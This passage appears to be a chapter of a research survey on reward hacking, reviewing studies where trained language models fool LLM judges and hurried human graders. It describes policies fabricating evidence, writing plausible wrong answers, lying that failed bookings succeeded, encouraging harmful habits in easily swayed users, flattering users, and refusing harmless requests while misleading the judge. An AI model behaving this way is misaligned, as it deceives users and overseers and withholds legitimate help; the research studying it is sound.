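Zheng and colleagues found that giving the same self-praising answer to every question won less than 1% of comparisons. A text built around the layout of the judge's evaluation form won 76.8%, because it confused the judge about what it was comparing. An automatic search then made small changes to an added passage and kept those that worked best, which raised the rate to 86.5%. The search did not use the benchmark's own questions, so the weakness was not specific to them.

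Training would not necessarily find such a text, because reward can strengthen only what the policy already writes, whereas a search can try any string. On one benchmark the successful texts averaged 205 tokens. A policy that gave each correct next token a 90% chance, which is far higher than is realistic for text this strange, would still write a text of that length only about once in 2.4 billion attempts. Many variants would presumably work as well, which improves the odds. But there is no obvious gradual route to any of them, since an answer that only praises itself gets almost no reward. Even the much simpler empty answers in Lyu and colleagues' study were too rare in the original policy to spread. A capable model that had read about such an attack might still reproduce it without any search.

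Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to ordinary training. They trained a small model to write instructions for a second model, which answered the questions and was not trained. A fixed judge scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the instruction writer learned only from those scores. The judge's average score rose from 7.29 to 7.93 for the smallest answering model and from 8.06 to 8.22 for the largest. Three judges not used in training also gave higher scores.

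The trained instructions did not make the answers better. Accuracy on mathematics and reasoning was 44.2% with them and 45.9% without, and human experts' ratings were 6.24 with them and 6.22 without. Reviewers who knew about possible attacks suspected 14% of the altered answers and 12% of the ordinary ones. Alazraki and colleagues noticed that the altered answers had clearer sections and headings, and suggested that layout alone may explain the higher scores.

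Their method gave training more freedom than usual. The judge never saw the instructions, so it couldn't penalize them for becoming repetitive or even meaningless, and a weak KL penalty let the writer move far from its starting point. A policy that writes its own answers has less freedom, because the judge reads everything it submits. But adding headings doesn't require much freedom. Most language models already use them in some answers, so ordinary training could strengthen the habit from the first round.

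## What happens when people with limited time do the grading

In the experiment by Alazraki and colleagues, instructions that raised a judge's scores barely changed human experts' ratings. Wen and colleagues tested whether training can also lead a policy to give wrong answers that people accept. They trained policies on automatic stand-ins for human approval, then paid 45 people to grade the policies' answers under time limits.

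### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The graders had the passage but only three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of it at 250 words a minute. The programming task used problems from APPS, a benchmark of difficult coding exercises. The graders had ten minutes and could run each program on their own inputs. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers.

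The true reward came from answers that three to five people had settled on without a time limit or, for programs, from the full set of tests. The human reward was the paid graders' verdict. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for training on the reading task. One was trained to imitate verdicts that people with no time limit had given on similar answers and arguments. The other was a general model built from data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two models' replies.

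For programming, the model was rewarded in training for passing the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the graders' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the graders' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and better than the full set of tests did (0.49). The graders' approval was therefore more closely related to passing simple tests than to correctness.

### More approval, about the same correctness

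| Setting | Rise in approval | Graders' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

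The approval and error figures also show where the extra approval went, if we treat correctness as unchanged. Approving one more wrong answer raises both figures, while rejecting one more right answer lowers approval and raises the error rate. In programming, both figures rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, approval rose by 6.0 points and errors by 15.6. That means readers approved about 11 more wrong answers and rejected about 5 more right answers in every 100, so they were not just more trusting but also worse at recognizing right answers.

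Carelessness doesn't explain the change. The readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for most graders, not just a few gullible ones (71%, 76% and 90% of them in the three settings). The programming figure comes from only ten people, though, and was barely significant (p = 0.049).

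More time might not fix every weakness in human grading. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's preferences just after they had chosen between texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Missing a swap is different from missing an error in an answer, but it suggests that some of the preferences used to train reward models are not very firm.

### What the wrong answers looked like

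The policy invented evidence for its wrong answers both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments stayed consistent and the invented evidence seemed to support them. One grader agreed with a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the policy had made up.

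The trained policy's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so graders relied on running tests instead of reading the code. The untrained policy's faulty programs typically failed the first test a grader wrote, while the trained policy's could pass all three to five. The graders' tests played no part in training, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict them. A simpler explanation is that the policy learned to write programs that handle small, ordinary inputs, which pass almost any simple test, whoever writes it. Writing such programs would be a broad habit of the kind Yue and Vance found, and it would work on any grader who tests only simple cases.

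This is concealment rather than relocation, as defined earlier, because the number of errors stayed about the same while people caught fewer of them. Individual programs also show no clear shift of errors into the untested cases. Wen and colleagues give the share of all tests passed for four pairs of faulty programs, and the trained policy's program passed a larger share in two pairs and a smaller share in the other two.

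For comparison, they trained policies directly on the true reward, and people graded the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and false accepts increased far less than under the imitation rewards. On the reading task, this comparison changes two things at once, because the true reward depended only on the answer, not the argument. The arguments were unconvincing, and graders often said they were unsure. The programming comparison is cleaner, since the main difference was whether a program had to pass two tests or all of them. Graders became more confident and better calibrated on that task.

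Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Earlier researchers had used one to detect faulty programs almost perfectly in a model with deliberately planted misbehaviour, but the probe did little better than chance on these policies.

### Faults in the set-up

The study's importance depends largely on its claim that its training followed a standard pipeline. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that claim. They had planned to build on the study's code, but the reading policies they trained with it gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Even the published starting model answered "B" in 88.5% of cases.

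A possible reason, found in the code, is that the training software cut each passage in both reading settings to roughly its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened training passages, and it judged that 88.6% lacked enough information to answer the questions. So the policy usually had to guess and then argue for its guess.

The reward models had even less information, because they scored answers and arguments without any of the passage. The task-specific model also lacked the passages when it was first trained on human verdicts, so it had little chance to learn what made an answer correct. The general model had been trained on ordinary conversations, but it still could not check an argument about a story it was not given.

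The faults in the programming experiment were milder. The software cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues think the token limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder to read, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if it explained most of the programming result.

### One setting, run again

They reran only the reading task with the general reward model. With the original code they got the original pattern, in which the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then made three changes together:

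1. Both the policy and the reward model received the full story.
2. Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, which can't take more than 4,096 tokens.
3. The policy reasoned before answering, and the reward model received more detailed instructions.

When the policy could earn reward by being right, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the training reward increased. In the original study, accuracy stayed near 50%.

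A follow-up run by Chandna and colleagues counts against their conclusion that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in this setting. The run kept the new model and prompts but withheld the full story again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story clearly produced most of the gain in accuracy. But the original pattern did not return, so the missing text can't have caused it alone. The change of model or prompts must have mattered too, and the researchers did not test those separately.

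Chandna and colleagues also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls while the training reward rises. The follow-up run didn't meet this definition, because the reward rose but accuracy stayed near chance. The result is still close to what Wen and colleagues described, since the policy's arguments scored better without being right more often. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their results don't show whether the arguments also became more misleading to people.

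### The reply, and what survives

In a reply included in the challenge's longer online version, the original authors say that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people in a hurry can't check a long text either. They never prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They now describe the work as a model organism, meaning an example of a problem that researchers build to study it, and accept that intention is a matter of degree.

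Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither limit. Earlier studies that withheld a text from judges also gave them help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that verified quotations.

The reply is reasonable for the reward model, since real graders often lack the source or the time to read it, but it is much weaker for the policy. Hiding most of the story from the policy removes its honest way to earn the reward, and this has nothing to do with the grader. We can therefore learn little from the reading results about a policy that could have answered correctly.

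Whatever the reason, these graders did accept more wrong answers from the trained policies. The programming result is better supported than the reading results, because most problem descriptions were complete, the reward reflected what graders actually did, and training on all the tests largely removed the effect. It still comes from ten graders and one small model.

Chandna and colleagues consider it clear in theory that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users. They question how much it happens in standard training on paid graders' feedback.

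Another experiment suggests a general rise in pleasing language. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect evaluator rating by 48%, to more than 80%. Misleading language also became more common. On questions about politics, weasel words rose by about 9.8%, and paltering (misleading people with true statements) rose by 4.1%.

### Learning which users to mislead

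A policy can become more persuasive to everyone without learning where its graders are weak. Behaving well with careful graders and badly with careless ones would be better evidence that it had learned this. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this behaviour with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Carroll also co-wrote the challenge to Wen and colleagues.

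The policy was a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. In most settings, a second copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The policy was then trained to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth, much as a company might use thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

In one setting, the policy tried to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool always failed. The user could not see the failure, as with the hidden installation errors in Lang and colleagues' theory. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking.

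The most important results come from a setting in which users sought help with problems such as gambling or overspending. Some users, whom Williams and colleagues call gameable, rewarded the policy for encouraging the harmful habit, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage their habits and still gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

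The gameable users may have mattered despite being only 2% of users because training used only the conversations with extreme ratings. The positive examples were the top-rated sixteenth, or 6.25%, of conversations. If these were selected from all users' conversations pooled together, gameable users could have supplied up to a third of them.

In these runs, the user's profile described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. A language model already associates those words with being easy to influence, so Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, with half the users gameable:

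- In one version the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learned to treat them differently, and did so faster than when the profile mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" made the safety-trained model more careful at first.
- In another version both groups opened the conversation identically, so the policy could identify gameable users only from what they said later. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others.

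Of these experiments, the colour version comes closest to testing whether a policy can learn where its grader is weak. A preference for red doesn't make anyone easier to influence, so the policy could learn what the colour meant only from the ratings. It then used the colour to predict when bad advice would earn a high rating. General persuasiveness can't explain why the policy would treat two users differently when they ask for the same help.

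The policy didn't need to understand its graders to do this, since a simple rule connecting red with encouragement would be enough. The result fits the view that policies learn patterns tied to visible features, as Yue and Vance's did with former states. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained policy to reason before replying, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Quite often the reasoning also showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit. In rare cases it gave harmful motives without appealing to the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

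Standard tests would have missed the problem, since the trained policy scored the same as the original on sycophancy and toxicity when 2% of users were gameable. Mixing safety data into training did little to help, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Filtering harmful conversations out of training worked somewhat better. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the policy from lying about success but not from steering users away from booking, which was harder to spot.

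Paid graders are usually harder to exploit because a policy has no information about the person who will grade it. It can learn only the weaknesses that graders share on average, such as skipping citations.

### What simulated users leave open

Williams and colleagues instructed some simulated users to be easily influenced, and those users reliably rewarded bad advice. Real people who are easily influenced may be less consistent and harder for a policy to recognise. The researchers argue that their results require only a small minority of such users. That seems plausible, but the policy must also be able to recognise them, and they must give enough feedback to affect training.

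Some of the settings were also artificial. In one, the booking tool failed every time, unlike real booking tools. In another, users who followed harmful advice always had a good experience afterwards. The policy and most of the users also came from the same model, so the policy could have been exploiting that model's quirks rather than human traits. Those quirks are less likely to be the whole explanation because harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

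Training on real users' reactions has caused problems, though the published cases involve general habits. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to the reward, which probably amplified the flattery, although other changes may have contributed. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

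*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat service whose developers decided against training directly on users' positive and negative reactions. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, and seldom gave one to a clarifying question. The balance of positive and negative reactions also varied with the kind of conversation, so a reward model could predict approval from the topic without assessing the reply.

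In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta built a reward model to predict which replies users would mark with a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving this reward no weight, a small weight or a larger one, and tested each on at least a million real prompts. The largest weight produced 28% more hearts. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the increase was roughly 28 hearts per 100,000 messages.

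The same version scored 16% lower on helpfulness. It also began to end conversations for no reason, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart. When prompts were unclear, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye on every turn.

This shows that a policy can learn a quirk in real people's feedback even when the feedback is very sparse. However, the quirk was shared. Han and colleagues found the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but they compared kinds of conversation rather than kinds of user, so their results can't show whether the chatbot had learned to treat more easily influenced people differently.

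## What happens when a language model does the grading

People are too slow and expensive to grade every answer in a long training run, so researchers studying prolonged training often use a model as the grader. They then check the results with a stronger model or an answer key that they keep out of training.

### True quality rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated one reward model as the ground truth. They used its preferences in place of human labels to train other reward models, optimised policies against those models, and tracked how the first model scored the policies' outputs.

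Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Under reinforcement learning, true reward follows

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

Here α sets how much the first changes improve true quality, and β sets how quickly further changes reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data used to train it. The slope of the curve is α − β − β ln d, so true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

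With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5. By d = 12.2 the policy is no better than when training began, and beyond that it is worse. Small changes in β matter a great deal:

| β (with α = 1) | Peak at d | True reward at the peak | Back to the starting level at d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 12.2 |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 28.0 |

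A somewhat better grader therefore allows much more useful training, but the formula has a peak for any β above zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study varied the number of preference labels but identified no explicit law for their effect.

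The curve gives one number for a whole answer, so it can't show whether errors moved from one part to another. But uneven improvement can't fully explain the half of the curve where true quality falls, because quality could not fall if the checked parts got better and the rest stayed the same.

### Wrong answers that read well

In Zhou's experiment with school mathematics, the policy judged its own answers and trained on pairs of them to prefer the ones it had accepted. The judge's pass rate climbed to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead, the pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three points, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

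Zhou then gave the policy's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in its training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of three, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The panel combined the policy's own judge with the Llama and Gemma judges. Its 55% is from the most favourable of three runs, which averaged 65%. When Zhou used the panel as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger judge kept out of training rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. A policy that learns to write more plausible errors therefore makes every judge on the panel more likely to accept them.

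This is concealment, since the number of wrong answers barely changed. It also happened on questions the policy had not trained on, whereas Yue and Vance found that accepted mistakes mostly do not carry over to other questions. Both results make sense if Zhou's policy learned a way of presenting wrong answers rather than a set of specific ones.

The inflation depends on how often the policy is wrong, because the judge's pass rate can exceed true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, about 84% of its answers were right and the gap was only 0.09. Chance also matters, since only three of five runs with a Gemma policy showed the inflation.

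In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on the same kind of mathematics, with worked solutions and separate judges that stayed fixed. In one accepted answer, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge scored this answer 0.82 out of 1.

Most accepted errors were less visible than that. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, 127 first went wrong in the plan, for example by leaving out a step, 54 contained an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread a number in the question. Arithmetic slips were about as common under the strongest judge as under weaker ones, so the policies were not simply exploiting weak judges' poor arithmetic. They weren't padding their answers either, since the accepted wrong answers were usually shorter than the rejected ones. Because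 the count covers only accepted answers from training, it doesn't show whether training changed the mix of errors.

Unlike Zhou's policies, some of Wang's became much less accurate. The smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% in 150 steps of training against a judge with 1 billion parameters, but stayed at 33% against the strongest judge. The larger policy fell from 61% to 43% against one weak judge. When the reward came from an answer key, the larger policy gained about five points and the smaller one made no clear gain. So besides letting existing errors through, a weak enough judge can let training replace right answers with wrong ones.

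### Answering before judging

Zhou closed most of the gap by making the judge write down its own answer before making any comparison. He had first told the same judge to work through the problem itself and reject anything doubtful, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. With the change, it accepted 1.2%. Both figures come from a sample of 128 questions, and the judge could see the policy's answer each time.

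A judge that reads the solution about the pictures sees three correct steps and a confident last line, and more convincing text can raise the score it gives. The policy writes that text, so training can make it more convincing. If the judge has already written 41 as the answer, only the final number matters, and the policy can't make 31 match by writing a more convincing solution.

A wrong answer can then pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. This limits false accepts to the judge's own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% in Zhou's experiment. The measured false-accept rate was lower because two wrong answers to the same problem often differ. Telling the judge to recheck doesn't provide this protection, since it may copy its "own" solution from the one it is grading.

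Zhou also used a version of this judge as the training reward, one that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented concealment, but the policy's accuracy on the math problems stayed flat.

The method needs answers that a program can compare and a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, Zhou used judges to pick the best of 16 programs instead of training a policy. When a judge with 8 billion parameters answered first, the gap between its pass rate and true quality fell from 0.38 to 0.23. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

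Much stronger models run into the same limit. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judge them, then started each new round from the highest-scoring ones. One task was to merge overlapping ranges of numbers. In two runs, 90 and 93 of 96 programs scored well but failed hidden tests, typically because they also merged ranges that only came close to each other. The judge quoted the faulty line of one program as a reason for giving it full marks. When the judge had to write its own program first, none of the 96 programs in either run scored well but failed the hidden tests.

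On a second task, reading durations written as text, grading got worse when the judge wrote its own program first. The judge's program accepted badly formed input, and the number of faulty programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge now missed faults that matched its own mistakes, rather than faults in programs that looked convincing. In one run, the surviving programs ended with the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's program.

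A more expensive judge was not always safer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, could reliably solve the first task, and when it judged under the ordinary method, only 4 of the run's 96 programs scored well but failed the hidden tests. Gozel suggests asking a judge to solve the tasks before relying on it, a check that cost pennies here. The study covers four small tasks and uses repeated selection rather than training. Gozel is founding a company in this field.

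### How soon training finds a weakness

An ordinary judge has many biases, so it is hard to tell when a policy has discovered a particular one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting biases deliberately. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against a rubric, and a second adds a bonus if the answer has a chosen feature. The first score tracks quality separately from the bonus.

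A model with 4 billion parameters went through eight training runs, which covered four planted preferences on each of two tasks. It learned to exploit the bonus in six of them.

| Task | What the judge favoured | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
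| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in the rest, and a ratio below 1 means it was less common. Features with higher odds ratios tended to catch on sooner, with a rank correlation of about −0.83 across the six runs. One likely reason is that training makes good answers more frequent, along with whatever features accompany them. Self-praise mostly came with weaker answers, so the bonus for it had to counteract the rest of the reward. A larger bonus sped up discovery but did not change this pattern.

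Once exploitation began, it spread quickly except in the run with the set format. When told to produce each feature, the model produced the set format in 66% of attempts and each of the other three features in at least 95%. In the two runs without exploitation, the rewarded feature may have been too rare for the model to discover during training.

These timings look more like selection than like a model inferring what its grader rewards. If the policy had inferred that the judge favored self-praise, we would expect the behavior to appear in fewer than 460 steps. But this evidence comes from only six runs of a small model.

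Every policy that exploited a planted bonus did worse on its own kind of task than a policy trained without one. On a medical benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. The policy that exploited particular words scored 44.4 and the one that exploited blessings scored 43.2, both slightly above the untrained model, but the one that exploited self-praise scored only 36.1. On an instruction-following benchmark, all three policies that exploited a bonus scored between 23.7 and 27.3, below the untrained model's 31.7. These results are not examples of relocation. The added words are useless rather than dangerous, although worse medical answers can matter to a patient.

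Wang's results count against the theory that, when nobody has planted a weakness in the judge, a judge further ahead of its policy in ability takes longer to fool. Wang compared pairs chosen to test this. A judge with 3 billion parameters was further ahead of the smaller policy than a judge with 7 billion was of the larger one, yet training fooled the 3-billion-parameter judge 2.6 to 3.5 times sooner, depending on the threshold. Gao and colleagues had also found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimised by about the same amount.

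Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less (a rank correlation of −0.69). Late in training, the best judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, and the others accepted 76 to 99%. Size was a poor predictor when comparing judges from different developers. Among three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters paired with the same policy, Qwen accepted 47% of wrong answers, Llama 76% and OLMo 89%.

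Twelve combinations of policy and judge were too few to show what determines the pace. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as their policies, so the results provide little evidence about the case that worries many researchers, in which a weak judge supervises a much more capable model.

### Outputs that fool the reference judge too

Language model judges sometimes accept outputs that don't resemble an answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges with ten nearly empty responses, some of them only punctuation. GPT-4o accepted such responses up to 35% of the time, whereas graders that the researchers had trained to resist them accepted almost none.

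Newer judges vary widely in how often they accept responses they should reject. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, where the judge was also given the correct answer, one 2026 Qwen model accepted a nearly empty response on 84.7% of problems. Another Qwen model from the same year accepted one of the tested responses on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4%, and the rest on none. A person would spot these failures immediately, so they matter mainly when nobody reads the outputs.

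In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a score, which might seem harder to fool, with judges that don't. The tasks were general requests such as writing an essay. They used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge, trained smaller judges to match its scores, and trained three policies against the smaller judges.

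When policies were trained against judges without reasoning, their own judge's scores climbed to nearly the maximum, while the reference judge's scores followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did not prevent the fall. A KL penalty and rubrics written by the reference judge did not prevent it either.

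With reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues would have reported a success if they had relied on those scores, but they read more than 100 outputs from one policy and found the same strategy in all of them. The policy refused harmless requests and surrounded the refusal with text that misled the judge about the rules and the quality of the response.

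The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions in several ways to warn about the pattern did not stop the strategy.

The reference judge was a poor hidden check partly because it was not independent of the reasoning judges, which had learned by imitating its written reasoning. A policy that fooled them had therefore trained against close copies of the reference judge. Reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues trained without that imitation gave the usual rise and fall. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training.

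A judge's agreement with the reference judge on fixed answers also did little to predict how a policy trained against it would behave. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a judge with rubrics but no reasoning scored 89.7 and a reasoning judge scored 89.3, yet the policies trained against them behaved very differently.

These results weaken the earlier argument about the "null models" of Zheng and colleagues, that ordinary training would rarely find an elaborate text that confuses a judge. In this case, training a small model for a long time did find one. The strategy could perhaps develop in stages, since language models already refuse some requests and comment on their own answers. The outputs were useless rather than risky, and although the strategy is an extreme form of concealment from LLM judges, people would notice that the essay was missing.

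### Credit for what the rubric lists

Rubrics break a judgement into many small ones, which makes it easier to see what a policy gained and lost. Mahmoud and colleagues used this to separate mistakes by the grader from gaps in the rubric. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular checkpoints, they counted how many times the grader newly gave a policy credit for a criterion and all three members of the reference panel rejected that credit.

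Under the weak grader, the rejected share of new credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. In medicine, the rejected share under the weak grader still rose by about 25 points when the policy had 14 or 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these undeserved credits by how the grader had gone wrong:

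- In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion.
- In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer left unstated or unsupported.
- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic or close to it but did not make the required claim.

These shares barely changed during training and were nearly the same for the two graders, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes. If the policy had been learning its grader's particular weaknesses, it should have come to favour the kind of mistake that was easiest to cause. The stable mix fits a broader habit of writing more text that seems relevant, but three categories are too coarse to rule out that the policy learned more specific weaknesses within them.

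A grader that applies the rubric perfectly can still reward worse answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that points from easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose a critical criterion has a weight of 5 and five easy ones have a weight of 2 each. An answer that meets the critical criterion and two easy ones gets 9 of 15 points, while an answer that misses the critical one but meets every easy one gets 10. Training on these scores can move effort away from the critical criterion even though the grader checks every criterion.

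The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical data also mostly rewarded answers for including things, such as facts or disclaimers. These criteria carried about 90% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted material carried less than 9%. It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

With the strong grader, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 86% of medical prompts. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy on 78%, and rated the answers from 1 to 7 as follows:

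| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

One judge's ratings of overall quality fell more with the weak grader than with the strong one, by 2.26 points versus 0.95 in medicine and 1.65 versus 0.31 in science.

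### Did errors move, and were they dangerous?

The medical ratings are the closest thing to relocation in these experiments. The answers improved on what the rubric listed but got worse on what it mostly left out. The fall in factual correctness is hard to interpret, however, because the answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The judges' instructions based that rating on the number of false claims, with the lowest score for five or more, so a policy could lose points just by making more claims of the same reliability.

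For a given prompt, answers that met more of the criteria for including something also tended to contain more wrong claims (a correlation of 0.20), as relocation requires. But the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed (−0.01), so there is little sign that individual claims became less reliable. A reader who acts on one false statement may still be worse off with the longer answer.

The medical runs are also the best place to look for risky content. After training, answers met 60% of the criteria that asked for a safety disclaimer, up from 26%, but their safety rating fell slightly. On prompts from HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the safety rating barely changed. The policy had learned to add the warnings the rubric rewarded without giving safer advice overall. The ratings don't show how much harm the extra wrong claims could do, and a small average change could hide a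 few dangerous answers.

None of these experiments tracks where errors occur in a long answer as training proceeds. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted undeserved credits by the kind of grading mistake, and Wang sorted errors by the kind of reasoning mistake. Zhou's mathematics answers are too short for position to matter much. The experiments therefore don't test whether training moves errors into the middle of long answers, where some fixed judges miss more of them.

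## Whether a better grader removes the gap or moves it

In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger grader made far fewer mistakes, but judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained policy. One response is to keep improving the grader. If it catches nearly everything and a monitor penalises misconduct, honest work should eventually earn the most reward. The opposing view is that the policy will learn to exploit whatever remains unchecked, so each repair only moves the errors.

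The two expectations differ about a monitor that catches most but not all cheating. Either total cheating falls, or the kinds the monitor misses grow to replace the kinds it catches. The outcome may depend on whether the policy can find and reproduce the monitor's errors, which Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey affects the harm from a grader's errors more than how common those errors are.

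### Three tasks with a known flaw

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda tested the effect of adding a monitor to a flawed reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on three tasks, with ten runs per condition.

- In the coding task, a program earned 3.0 for passing its tests and 0.5 for compiling, but a flaw in the set-up let a program replace the tests.
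- In the medical task, patients suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. An answer earned 1.0 for agreeing with a physician and 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient.
- In the biography task, the reward combined the number of facts, the share of them that a reference text supported, and the quality of the writing. The number of facts counted double.

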